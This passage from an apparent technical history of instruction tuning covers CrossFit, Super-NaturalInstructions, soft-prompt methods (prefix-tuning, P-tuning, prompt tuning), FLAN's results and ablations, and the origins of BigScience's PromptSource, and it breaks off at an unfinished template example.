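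The gain was 35.1% with 120 training tasks and 20 test tasks chosen at random, and 16.9% when all the NLI tasks were held out and BART had trained only on other kinds of classification. Ye and colleagues also tried three meta-learning algorithms, which are designed to help a model adapt quickly, but ordinary multitask training beat all three in four of the eight task splits they tested.

Their most surprising result came from changing the training tasks while testing on the same ten classification tasks. Training on 45 other classification tasks gave a gain of 11.7%, and training on 45 tasks of other kinds gave 11.9%. The variety that Khashabi and colleagues had avoided in UnifiedQA did no harm here on average, and similarity of format was a poor guide to which tasks would help each other. Using eight times as many training examples per task raised the gain by only about 4%.

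*Muppet* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a Facebook paper from January 2021, had already added a round of multitask training before ordinary fine-tuning, using 46 datasets and 4.8 million examples. It gave the model separate output layers for different tasks or kinds of task instead of describing the tasks in words. With fewer than about 15 datasets, the extra round could make later results worse, but beyond that, performance improved steadily with more datasets. This may be one reason smaller mixtures such as T5's gave disappointing results.

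### Small models, examples and fixed formats

Natural Instructions and CrossFit used small models. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed the public collections of instruction data, listed a 140-million-parameter BART for both, compared with 137 billion parameters for FLAN. The large effect of size in Zhong and colleagues' results suggests that using small models held the scores down. But instructions still improved BART's scores, so the main finding of Natural Instructions doesn't depend on a large model. Nobody could tell from BART's results whether the same method would work well enough to be useful at FLAN's size.

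Another objection is that the prompts contained solved examples, and a model that merely imitates examples isn't following an instruction. The survey describes the contribution of Natural Instructions as detailed few-shot prompts. The full instructions did include examples, but Mishra and colleagues also trained BART with only the prompt and definition, and it scored 30, against 32 with the full instructions. The examples were important for writing questions but unnecessary for most of the other tasks. Zhong and colleagues used no examples. The objection applies better to CrossFit, where BART trained on examples of every test task.

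Longpre and colleagues also criticised the common practice of tuning a model for one kind of prompt, either with examples or without. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter T5, making 5% of the training prompts few-shot greatly improved zero-shot results. Natural Instructions has a single set of instructions for each task, and Mishra and colleagues used the same layout in training and testing. Zhong and colleagues varied the wording, but every prompt was a yes-or-no question. Neither team tested the effect of changing the prompt's form, so the criticism seems right on this point.

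### Super-NaturalInstructions

In April 2022, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra et al., 2022) enlarged the dataset to 1,616 tasks of 76 types, in 55 languages, with help from 88 contributors. It simplified the fields by merging the things to avoid and the points of emphasis into the definition and dropping the title and prompt.

Super-NaturalInstructions held out 12 types of task, including 119 English tasks, and removed any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. This left 757 English tasks for training. Tk-Instruct is the name it gave to the versions of T5 fine-tuned on those tasks. The largest had 11 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the earlier BART.

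They also ran the missing test of changes in format, using a 3-billion-parameter version. The scores are ROUGE-L on the unseen English tasks.

| Prompts in training | Tested with definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

A model trained only on examples could make little use of a definition, but training on both examples and definitions largely solved the problem. Wang and colleagues also trained a model with only a short label for each task, made up of the dataset's name and the task's category, much like T5's prefixes. When tested with such labels on new tasks, it scored 21.2, less than half the score of the model trained and tested with definitions.

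Adding training tasks kept improving the results, but adding examples of each task stopped helping at about 64, which fits with what Ye and colleagues had found. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A T5 with 770 million parameters trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost the same as a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 tasks.

For the main comparison, every model received the definition and two positive examples.

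| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L on unseen English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the output of an example | none | 28.5 |
| T5, without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by 9.9 ROUGE-L points with a sixteenth of the parameters. BART had trailed a model trained on the test tasks by more than 30 points, and Tk-Instruct closed much of that gap. The result doesn't seem to be an artifact of the metric, since crowd workers' judgments of the outputs closely matched the ROUGE-L scores. They rated Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference answer 77% of the time.

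The format of the prompts still gave Tk-Instruct an advantage, because it had trained on hundreds of tasks laid out the same way. T0 did hardly better than an untuned T5, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the very different style of its training prompts. InstructGPT may have suffered from the same mismatch. Its training data may also have overlapped with the test tasks, which would have helped it, but nobody outside OpenAI could check because the data hadn't been released. Because of the cost, Wang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on only 20 examples per task, using the engine text-davinci-001.

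Models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions did less well on tests in other formats. Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several collections and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Without solved examples in the prompt, it scored 35.6 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, 41.4 after training on the original FLAN data, and 46.1 after training on an expanded version of T0's data. The gap between Super-NaturalInstructions and FLAN was wider on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the scores were 10.4 and 28.1.

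## Soft prompts, the rival method of 2021

The models of April 2021 took prompts in words, and their results depended on the wording. Untuned models had the same weakness. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) showed in *GPT Understands, Too* how severe it could be with BERT, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text. They tested whether BERT could name the country where a place lies, using prompts with the place at [X] and the model's answer at [Y].

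| Prompt | Correct first answers |
|---|---|
| [X] is located in [Y]. | 31.3% |
| [X] is located in which country or state? [Y]. | 19.8% |
| [X] is located in which country? [Y]. | 31.4% |
| [X] is located in which country? In [Y]. | 51.1% |

Adding the word "In" to a prompt raised the score by almost 20 points. Liu and colleagues compared searching for the best prompt to looking for a needle in a haystack, and pointed out that the search often requires an impractically large set of labelled examples.

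Instruction tuning changes the model so that ordinary wording works better. Between January and April 2021, three papers instead proposed replacing the prompt's words with trained vectors. A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. A typed prompt can use only the embeddings of real tokens, but a soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that can take any values, and training finds the values that work best. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) calls soft prompts "continuous prompts".

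### Prefix-tuning

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, built on the observation that context can steer a model without changing its parameters. Putting "Barack" in the context, for instance, makes "Obama" a much more probable next word. They wanted a context that would make a model do a whole task, such as turning "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into "Starbucks serves coffee." In their early trials, plain instructions worked with GPT-3 but failed with GPT-2 and BART.

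They therefore trained the context. Their method adds a few positions, the prefix, in front of the input. At an ordinary position i, the model computes its internal state hᵢ from the token zᵢ and the states to its left. At a prefix position, the state is a row of a trained matrix P:

- hᵢ = P[i], if i is in the prefix
- hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, all earlier states), otherwise

The state includes the output of every layer, so the prefix affects the computation in each one. Training adjusts P to make the correct output more probable and leaves the model's parameters frozen.

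For a dataset of restaurant descriptions, Li and Liang trained a prefix of about 250,000 numbers for a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Prefix-tuning scored 69.7 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference texts), compared with 68.2 for full fine-tuning. It did slightly worse at summarizing news stories with BART, scoring 35.05 ROUGE-L when the prefix was 0.1% of the model's size and 36.05 at 2%, compared with 37.25 for fine-tuning. With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefix-tuning beat fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average.

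Li and Liang also tried training vectors at the input only. This reached a BLEU score of at most 62.2 on the restaurant data, and they concluded that a soft prompt needs to act on every layer.

### P-tuning

In March, Liu and colleagues introduced P-tuning, which places trained vectors around the words of each example. To recall facts with BERT, they used three vectors before the subject, three between the subject and the gap, and three after the gap. They used a small network to produce the vectors during training, which made the vectors depend on one another, and discarded the network afterwards.

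On a set of about 29,000 facts, BERT's accuracy rose from 31.7% with handwritten prompts to 52.3% with P-tuning, which left the model frozen. The accuracy of MegatronLM, an 11-billion-parameter model, rose from 23.1% to 64.2%. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that language models contain far more knowledge than handwritten prompts had revealed. That is probably partly true, but the vectors were trained on similar facts, so they may also encode which answers are common.

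P-tuning still needed some good wording. On one NLI dataset, adding a question mark after the hypothesis made a big difference. For SuperGLUE, Liu and colleagues trained the model's parameters along with the vectors, which gave up the saving from keeping the model frozen.

### Prompt tuning and its parameter count

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced the simplest version in April 2021 in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They put trained vectors before the input of a frozen T5 and added nothing else.

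Suppose the Maria pair takes up 20 tokens. T5 looks up their embeddings, which form a matrix X with 20 rows and d columns, where d is the width of the model. The soft prompt is a second matrix, P, with p rows and d columns. Stacking P on top of X gives an input with p + 20 rows, which the model processes as usual. The loss is the one used in instruction tuning, except that each probability now depends on P as well as X. Only P changes during training, so each task costs p × d parameters. The largest T5 has a width of 4,096, and Lester and colleagues normally used 100 vectors:

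100 × 4,096 = 409,600 parameters

The model has about 11.1 billion parameters, roughly 27,000 times as many as the soft prompt. Full fine-tuning produces a separate 42 GiB copy of the model for each task, while a soft prompt stored at the same four bytes per number takes up about 1.6 MB. One frozen model can also handle requests for different tasks in the same batch, because only the vectors in front of each input differ.

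Larger models need longer vectors, but width grows much more slowly than total size. With 100 vectors, the soft prompt becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the model:

| T5 version | Parameters in the model | Width | Parameters in the soft prompt | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77 million | 512 | 51,200 | 0.066% |
| Base | 248 million | 768 | 76,800 | 0.031% |
| Large | 783 million | 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.013% |
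| XL | 2.8 billion | 2,048 | 204,800 | 0.007% |
| XXL | 11.1 billion | 4,096 | 409,600 | 0.004% |

### Closing the gap with fine-tuning

Prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning on the smaller versions of T5, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters, with an average SuperGLUE score of 90.5, it matched even a stronger form of fine-tuning that trained one model on all the SuperGLUE tasks together. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to methods that train few parameters, reported that prompt tuning becomes comparable with full fine-tuning at around 10 billion parameters.

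This probably explains why Li and Liang got poor results from vectors at the input alone. Their GPT-2 had 345 million parameters, and Lester and colleagues also found prompt tuning inferior at that size. The largest T5 did well with a single trained vector, and it hardly mattered whether the vectors started as random numbers or as the embeddings of the permitted answers. For most of the smaller models, the number of vectors and their starting values both made a clear difference.

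Prompt tuning also beat GPT-3's few-shot prompts by a wide margin. A prompt-tuned T5 with 783 million parameters did better than GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, GPT-3 was given only a handful of solved examples, while the soft prompts were learned from full training sets, with 9,427 examples for BoolQ and 100,730 for the largest dataset. Lester and colleagues also used SuperGLUE's development examples both to decide when to stop training and to report the scores, which would make the scores slightly too high.

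A frozen model also had an advantage when the test data differed from the training data. When both methods were trained on questions about Wikipedia articles, prompt tuning scored 94.8 F1 on new questions of the same kind and fine-tuning scored 94.9. On questions about textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and fine-tuning 54.3. That gap was exceptional, since the differences on five other datasets were under 2 points and two of them favored fine-tuning.

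Nobody can read a soft prompt as an instruction. Lester and colleagues looked up the real tokens whose embeddings were closest to each trained vector. Many of the vectors for BoolQ were close to words such as "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science. The vectors may give the model information about the subject matter, but the nearest tokens made little sense when read in sequence.

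### The adapted T5 that became T0

Lester and colleagues had to change T5 before prompt tuning worked reliably. T5 was originally trained to fill in pieces removed from a text. For example, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" might lose "for inviting" and "last", with a marker left in each gap. The target was the missing words, also separated by markers. T5 had therefore never trained on text without markers, and every target began with one.

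Fine-tuning easily trains away the model's tendency to produce markers, but a soft prompt has to work around it because the model's parameters are fixed. With the original T5, the three middle sizes never learned to produce a permitted answer on many of the tasks, so they scored zero on those. They often copied part of the input or produced nothing.

Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 for another 100,000 steps on ordinary text continuation, a tenth as many steps as its original training. They needed to do this only once for each model size, since every task could use the same adapted model. They released the adapted models, and Sanh, Webson and colleagues built T0 on the 11-billion-parameter one for a similar reason, since T5's original task of filling in missing pieces of text is unlike writing an answer to a prompt.

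Adaptation alone didn't make T5 good at following typed prompts. When Lester and colleagues gave the adapted models GPT-3's prompts, the models did far worse than GPT-3 models of comparable size. T0 started from an adapted T5 model and was then trained on many prompted tasks.

### Soft prompts on an instruction-tuned model

Brian Lester, who also worked on FLAN, ran an experiment for Wei and colleagues that compared soft prompts on FLAN and on its base model, LaMDA-PT. He trained ten vectors for each SuperGLUE task, using either 32 examples or the full training set. For each task, he used a version of FLAN that had not been trained on any dataset from that task's cluster.

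CB and RTE in the table are NLI datasets. MultiRC scores are F1, and the others are accuracy.

| Dataset | LaMDA-PT, 32 examples | FLAN, 32 examples | LaMDA-PT, full data | FLAN, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 55.5 | 77.5 | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| CB | 55.4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 98.2 |
| CoPA | 87.0 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| MultiRC | 65.4 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| ReCoRD | 78.0 | 80.8 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
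| RTE | 52.4 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 91.7 |
| WiC | 51.6 | 57.8 | 54.9 | 74.0 |
| WSC | 65.4 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 86.5 |
| Average | 63.8 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 87.4 |

FLAN did better in all 16 comparisons. With 32 examples, its lead was more than 10 points on four of the eight datasets and more than 30 on both NLI datasets. FLAN's average with 32 examples was only about a point below LaMDA-PT's with the full training sets. LaMDA-PT seems to have learned almost nothing from 32 examples on some tasks. On BoolQ, for example, it scored 55.5, while always answering "yes" would score about 62.

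A soft prompt contains no written task description, so FLAN's lead can't come only from understanding such descriptions better. Instruction tuning must also have changed something more general, perhaps the model's tendency to answer a question rather than continue the text.

Typed instructions needed no examples, and on FLAN they sometimes worked as well as soft prompts. They averaged 80.2 on BoolQ, better than the soft prompt trained on 32 examples. On CB they averaged 64.1, more than 23 points below the soft prompt, and their scores varied widely with the wording. A small labelled dataset could therefore still be worth using on an instruction-tuned model.

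### Why the public types instructions

Research on soft prompts continued after 2021. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* noted that they use extremely few parameters but slow the model down, since it has to process the extra vectors with every input. Li and Liang had considered this slowdown negligible because a graphics processor can handle the whole prefix in parallel. *Efficient Prompt Tuning by Multi-Space Projection and Prompt Fusion* (2024) tested a variant meant to improve the method on the smaller T5 models. On the version with about 780 million parameters, the variant did better on SuperGLUE than both ordinary prompt tuning and full fine-tuning. If that result holds more widely, soft prompts may not need a model of 10 billion parameters to be competitive.

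Soft prompts still require labelled examples and a training run for each new task. Training 100 vectors for the largest T5 on BoolQ took nearly four hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips. That is reasonable for a company that needs to sort millions of similar messages, but it makes no sense for someone who wants to ask one question about Maria's car, has no labelled examples, and may never ask anything similar again.

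Training a soft prompt also requires access to the model's internal calculations, while a typed instruction requires only a way to enter text. The user can read the instruction and change it if the answer is wrong. People can try the same instruction on any model, but a soft prompt is tied to the model it was trained on. For example, vectors of length 4,096 don't fit a T5 with a width of 2,048.

Li and Liang imagined giving each of millions of users a private prefix trained on that user's own data. This could adapt a model to a person's habits, but the person would still need some way to state a particular request. With instruction tuning, developers train the model on labelled data before release, so users don't have to supply labelled data or train anything themselves. Wei and colleagues expected that instruction-tuned models might require less data and expertise to use, and warned that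 easier access could increase the risks as well as the benefits.

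## FLAN at Google, September 2021

In September 2021, Wei and colleagues tried instruction tuning on LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model roughly the size of GPT-3. Maarten Bosma had the original idea and built the first version. OpenAI already offered a model of similar size, the "Instruct Series", but had not yet released a paper about it. The team remarked that OpenAI's goals appeared similar to their own.

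### Ten templates for each of 62 datasets

Wei and colleagues sorted 62 public datasets from the online TensorFlow Datasets catalogue into twelve clusters. Eleven have a theme: natural language inference, reading comprehension, closed-book question answering (answering from memory), commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension with commonsense, coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentiment, paraphrase, translation, summarization, and turning structured data into text. The twelfth holds miscellaneous tasks, such as math problems and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

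The Google researchers wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, about 620 in all, and most instructions were a single sentence. Datasets in the same cluster needed their own templates because "is this movie review positive" doesn't suit a restaurant review. The training code picked one of the ten at random for each example.

Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task. With a dataset of film reviews, a model normally receives a review and learns to produce a label such as "negative". The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the paper gives the reversed instruction "Write a negative movie review", which uses the same data to train the model to produce a review with that label.

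When a task had a fixed set of answers, the prompt ended with the word OPTIONS and a list of those answers. During tuning the target is always on the list, so the model should soon learn to give almost no probability to other words, as the newsletter explains. Free-text tasks such as translation needed no list.

### The size of the tuning run

Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from any dataset and applied T5's mixing rule with the cap K set to 3,000. A dataset with 30,000 examples therefore had the same share of the mixture as one with 3,000. CB, an NLI dataset, had 200 training examples, so its share was one-fifteenth of theirs.

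They tuned the model for 30,000 steps with 8,192 tokens in each:

30,000 × 8,192 = 245,760,000 tokens

LaMDA-PT's pretraining corpus contains 2.49 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as many, but the model may not have processed all of it. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on the dialogue system, gives a pretraining batch of 256,000 tokens, so one pass through the corpus would have taken about 9.7 million steps. Wei and colleagues mentioned only that the tuning steps were less than 2% of the pretraining steps, which implies at least 1.5 million pretraining steps, or about 384 billion tokens. Even on this lowest estimate, tuning added only about 0.06% to the text the model had processed. Bosma and Wei compared tuning to dessert after the main course of pretraining.

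### A separate model for each test

Kelvin Guu proposed the clusters and the rule of leaving out a whole cluster at a time. To test performance on NLI, the team tuned LaMDA-PT on the other clusters. For translation, they started again from LaMDA-PT and tuned another model without the translation cluster. "FLAN" therefore refers to a group of models, and its scores on different clusters come from different models.

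The researchers made extra exclusions for clusters that were obviously close. Besides separating paraphrase from NLI, they left both reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning out of training when they tested the cluster that combines the two. But they acknowledged that sorting tasks into clusters is partly subjective, and some closely related datasets seem to have stayed in training. OpenBookQA and ARC both contain four-option multiple-choice science questions, but OpenBookQA is in the reading-comprehension cluster and ARC is in the closed-book one. Under the stated rule, the model tested on either had trained on the other. CoQA and QuAC, two datasets of conversational questions, are in the leftover cluster, so they would have remained in training during the reading-comprehension tests.

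Shared wording could also help a model on a new cluster. The printed BoolQ example has the instruction "Can we conclude that can i get canadian citizenship if my grandfather was canadian?", which is clumsy but very close to FLAN's NLI instructions.

### Scores against LaMDA-PT and GPT-3

The table gives two zero-shot scores for FLAN, the average over all the templates for the dataset and the score from the template that did best on a small development set. ANLI R3 and CB are NLI datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions test whether the model can answer questions from memory, and in StoryCloze the model chooses between two endings for a short story. The translation scores are BLEU and the rest are accuracy.

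| Dataset | LaMDA-PT zero-shot | LaMDA-PT few-shot | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | FLAN, average template | FLAN, best development template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R3 | 39.3 | 40.7 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| CB | 42.9 | 34.8 | 46.4 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 83.9 |
| BoolQ | 81.0 | 79.7 | 60.5 | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.8 | 50.6 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| TriviaQA | 21.9 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
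| Natural Questions | 3.2 | 22.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 18.6 | 20.7 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 27.2 | 40.6 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 93.4 |

With the prompt template that did best on the development set, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 has 38 billion more parameters. FLAN also beat few-shot GPT-3 on several, including ANLI, BoolQ and OpenBookQA. On most datasets, it scored below smaller models fine-tuned for the task.

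Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT gives a better measure of what tuning added, since the two models share their pretraining. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT the prompts that OpenAI had designed for GPT-3, because with plain instructions it scored near zero on most tasks that required writing text. They did not adapt those prompts to LaMDA-PT, which probably lowered its scores a little.

In translation and trivia, FLAN's zero-shot scores are close to LaMDA-PT's few-shot scores. LaMDA-PT could evidently translate German already, since a few solved examples raised its score from 20.8 to 36.8. Tuning mostly removed the need for those examples. On OpenBookQA, however, FLAN's average is almost 27 points above LaMDA-PT's few-shot score, so tuning did more than replace examples. Training on ARC may account for some of this gain. The list of options may also have helped by letting the model compare the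 four answers.

BoolQ adds almost nothing to the case for tuning. FLAN beat GPT-3 easily, but so did LaMDA-PT, which scored slightly higher than FLAN's average.

FLAN did worst on commonsense and coreference tasks that ask for the best continuation of a text. It beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such datasets and zero-shot GPT-3 on two. On HellaSwag, for instance, FLAN averaged 56.4 to LaMDA-PT's 57.0. Wei and colleagues explained that these tasks are already ordinary text prediction, so an instruction adds little. This explains why scores might stay level, but not why FLAN averaged 67.8 on ReCoRD, where LaMDA-PT reached 87.6 with one solved example. It also doesn't explain why tuning raised the score by almost 13 points on StoryCloze, which asks for a continuation too.

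### Choosing the template

Picking a template by its development score requires labelled examples, usually 200 but 50 for CB. A user with a new request has none, so the average score over templates better indicates what that user could expect. Picking the best-scoring template gave FLAN no unusual advantage over GPT-3, however, because Brown and colleagues had also used development data to write GPT-3's prompts.

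Using FLAN's average scores would change the count of 20 very little. FLAN's average is higher than GPT-3's zero-shot score on all 18 datasets outside the seven for commonsense and coreference. One of the 20 wins could well be lost, since FLAN averaged 67.3 on Winogrande, a coreference dataset, and GPT-3 scored 70.2.

Template choice matters more in the comparison with few-shot GPT-3. On CB, FLAN's average is 18 points below GPT-3's few-shot score, while the chosen template puts it 1.8 points above. CB's test set has 56 examples, so 1.8 points is a single answer. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, FLAN's average of 74.5 is slightly below GPT-3's few-shot score of 74.8, while its chosen template scored 77.5. On the first round of ANLI, however, the chosen template scored 46.4, below the average of 47.7.

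### More clusters, datasets and templates

Jason Wei designed and ran a series of ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see what it contributes. In the first, he held out natural language inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, and tuned models on between one and seven other clusters, added from largest to smallest. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. Because he tried only one order, the results don't show which clusters helped most.

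Adding datasets within clusters also helped. Going from one dataset per cluster to four improved performance by almost 10% on average. The number of templates hardly mattered. With one dataset per cluster, ten templates were only slightly better than one, and with four datasets per cluster the difference disappeared. Wei and colleagues had written ten templates to stop the model from fitting too closely to any particular wording, and they found this result striking. It suggests that, at least for models of this size, they could have skipped most of the template writing and added more datasets instead.

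### Tuning hurt the smaller models

With the same clusters held out, Wei compared tuned and untuned models of five sizes: 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved every model by a wide margin on the tasks used in tuning. On held-out tasks, it made the three smaller models worse and helped only the two largest. Their average gain was about 15 percentage points, according to the newsletter.

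Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks may use up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left to learn to follow instructions in general. The experiment didn't test this directly. It also used a single split of the clusters, and they conceded that rotating the held-out clusters would have been better.

The amount of pretraining is another possible cause. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists instruction tuning among methods that help only above a certain scale. It gives the pretraining computation as 7 × 10²¹ operations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.3 × 10²³ for the 68-billion-parameter model, which is about 19 times as much computation for a model only 8.5 times as large. Since computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, the larger model must have trained on about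 twice as much text. The smaller models might therefore have gained from tuning with more pretraining. The paper also notes that T0 had shown gains with smaller encoder-decoder models, so 8 billion parameters is not a general minimum.

### Dataset names in place of instructions

To find out whether the instructions themselves mattered, Wei and colleagues tuned two more kinds of model on the same tasks. One received only the raw inputs and targets, with nothing to identify the task. The other also received a tag naming the task and dataset, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs". The first row below averages LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores on the same datasets, obtained with GPT-3's prompts, and is not part of their comparison.

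| Prompts in tuning | Prompts in the test | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Names | Names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

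Tuning on inputs alone gave no overall improvement over the untuned model, which rules out that any multitask training would have done as well. Tuning with names gave about half of the gain from instructions, and instructions scored more than 8 points higher than names. A name such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French" partly describes the task, so the names weren't arbitrary labels.

The names did 4 points better than instructions on NLI. Wei and colleagues attributed this mostly to CB, where the model using names scored 83.9 and FLAN averaged 64.1. Both averaged about 54 on the other four NLI datasets. The advantage of full instructions in this experiment therefore comes from the other three clusters, especially reading comprehension and closed-book questions.

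### Adding solved examples

Wei and colleagues also tuned and tested FLAN with solved examples in the prompt, much as Mishra and colleagues had done with BART. Each example contained the instruction, an input and its answer, and the new input followed in the same format. They used up to 16 examples and kept the whole prompt under 960 tokens.

The examples improved the average for every cluster and helped most where answers were long or could take many forms. The average score on Natural Questions rose from 18.6 to 27.2. On WebNLG, where the model turns database facts into sentences, ROUGE-L rose from 43.4 to 58.8. The examples also made the wording of the instruction less important. On CB, the standard deviation between templates fell from 14.7 points to 4.4, and the average rose from 64.1 to 82.6. MultiRC's score, however, fell from 74.5 to 69.2.

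### Overlap with the pretraining data

Some test questions could have appeared in LaMDA-PT's pretraining corpus, which was almost five times the size of GPT-3's. Maarten Bosma and Jason Wei checked for this using the GPT-3 paper's method. They flagged any test example that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the corpus, then compared the score on the unflagged examples with that on the whole test set.

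For many datasets, FLAN scored nearly the same on the whole set as on the clean examples alone. On BoolQ, where 77% of the examples were clean, it scored 76.5 on the whole set and 76.3 on the clean examples. On ANLI R3, the clean score was about a point higher. StoryCloze, FLAN's clearest success among the commonsense tasks, was almost entirely clean.

The comparison is useless for the first two rounds of ANLI, because only 14 of the 1,000 examples in the first round and 21 of the 1,000 in the second were clean. Bosma and Wei found that more than 97% of the overlaps were in the premises, which come from Wikipedia. They thought, probably rightly, that the overlap was unlikely to have raised the scores, because having seen a premise before doesn't reveal whether a newly written hypothesis follows from it.

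The check is much weaker for tasks that ask for a continuation, where a memorised sentence would help most. Scores on the clean examples were 2.7% lower on ReCoRD and 1.7% lower on PIQA, a dataset of practical questions with two options. But FLAN's scores in this check are strangely low. It scored 23.7 on PIQA, although guessing would get 50 and its average in the main results was 80.9. On ReCoRD it scored 4.6, compared with 67.8 in the main results. The paper calls the differences from the main results slight and attributes them to using a single template, which can't be right for these datasets. The check must have scored the answers in some other way, so it provides little evidence about overlap on these tasks. But FLAN's advantage over GPT-3 is mostly on other tasks, so the headline result doesn't depend on these.

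### Short inputs and simple failures

FLAN could take only 1,024 tokens of input. Most documents in the summarization datasets are longer than that, so Wei and colleagues never tested summarization, even though it was the largest cluster in the training data. The model was also expensive to run. It was trained mostly on English and translated much better into English than out of it, averaging 36.8 BLEU from Romanian to English and 16.7 from English to Romanian.

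In informal trials, FLAN could put a sentence into the past tense or suggest search terms related to a query, but it failed at other simple tasks. When asked for the second word of a sentence, it gave the wrong answer. GPT-2 had failed the same kind of task in the Turking Test. When asked to answer a question in Danish, FLAN translated the question into Danish instead.

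## How PromptSource and the BigScience workshop produced the prompts for T0

A few researchers at Google wrote FLAN's roughly 620 templates, while volunteers in BigScience, an open research workshop, wrote the prompts for T0. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, coordinated the workshop, which used a French public supercomputer.

### A one-year workshop

Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face began discussing the project in late 2020 and early 2021 with GENCI and IDRIS, the two organisations behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) recalled in *BigScience* that the machine had close to 2,700 GPUs and that the talks soon turned to training a model with about 100 billion parameters. According to BigScience's *Short history*, the founders applied for 5 million hours of computing time in February 2021.

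They objected to the way companies controlled the largest models. In BigScience's *Introduction*, they wrote that outsiders couldn't properly study GPT-3 without its training data or the versions of its parameters saved during training. They took CERN as their model, where physicists from many institutions share one very large instrument.

The workshop opened online on 28 April 2021, as BigScience's *Kick off event April 28th 2021* records, and its organisers planned for it to last one year. Ten proposed working groups grew to 30, covering subjects from data governance to the project's carbon footprint. Their common goal was a large multilingual model, which became BLOOM, and T0 was a smaller project within that effort.

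BigScience listed prompt engineering as part of modeling, and Victor Sanh and Stephen Bach chaired both groups. The modeling group wanted a model that could "answer in natural language any prompted query expressed in natural language" without being given solved examples. It also wanted to make prompting less "accidental" than in GPT-3, and expected this might take "small shared manual labor to create prompting instances". That work eventually produced more than 2,000 prompts.

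Webson and colleagues put BigScience at 600 researchers from 50 countries, and by the end of the year BigScience (2021) counted more than 900 from over 60. Most of them probably did little, since everyone who joined became an adviser by default, and an adviser's main commitment was to read a newsletter every two weeks. Akiki and colleagues mapped 308 participants in 38 countries who had at least one traced contribution. Only 36 people contributed to the prompts, according to the T0 paper.

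Webson and colleagues used the Jean Zay supercomputer only to process data and evaluate models for T0. They trained all the models on Google's TPU chips, with credits that Google had given to Hugging Face.

### From a row of data to an input and a target

The prompt group created PromptSource, a program for writing, testing and sharing prompts, so that dozens of people could write templates that would all work with the same training code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's code repository to 19 May 2021, three weeks after the workshop opened.

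The PromptSource team first tried writing each template in Python, which allowed almost anything but made the prompts hard to analyse or modify automatically (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). Fixed rules would have been easier to analyse, but the team couldn't list enough of them to cover so many datasets. They settled on Jinja, a templating language originally designed for producing web pages.

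Suppose the Maria pair is a row in SNLI, an NLI dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs:

```
premise:     Maria sold her car on Monday.
hypothesis:  Maria once owned a car.
label:       0
```

The documentation for BigScience's *PromptSource* includes this template for SNLI:

```
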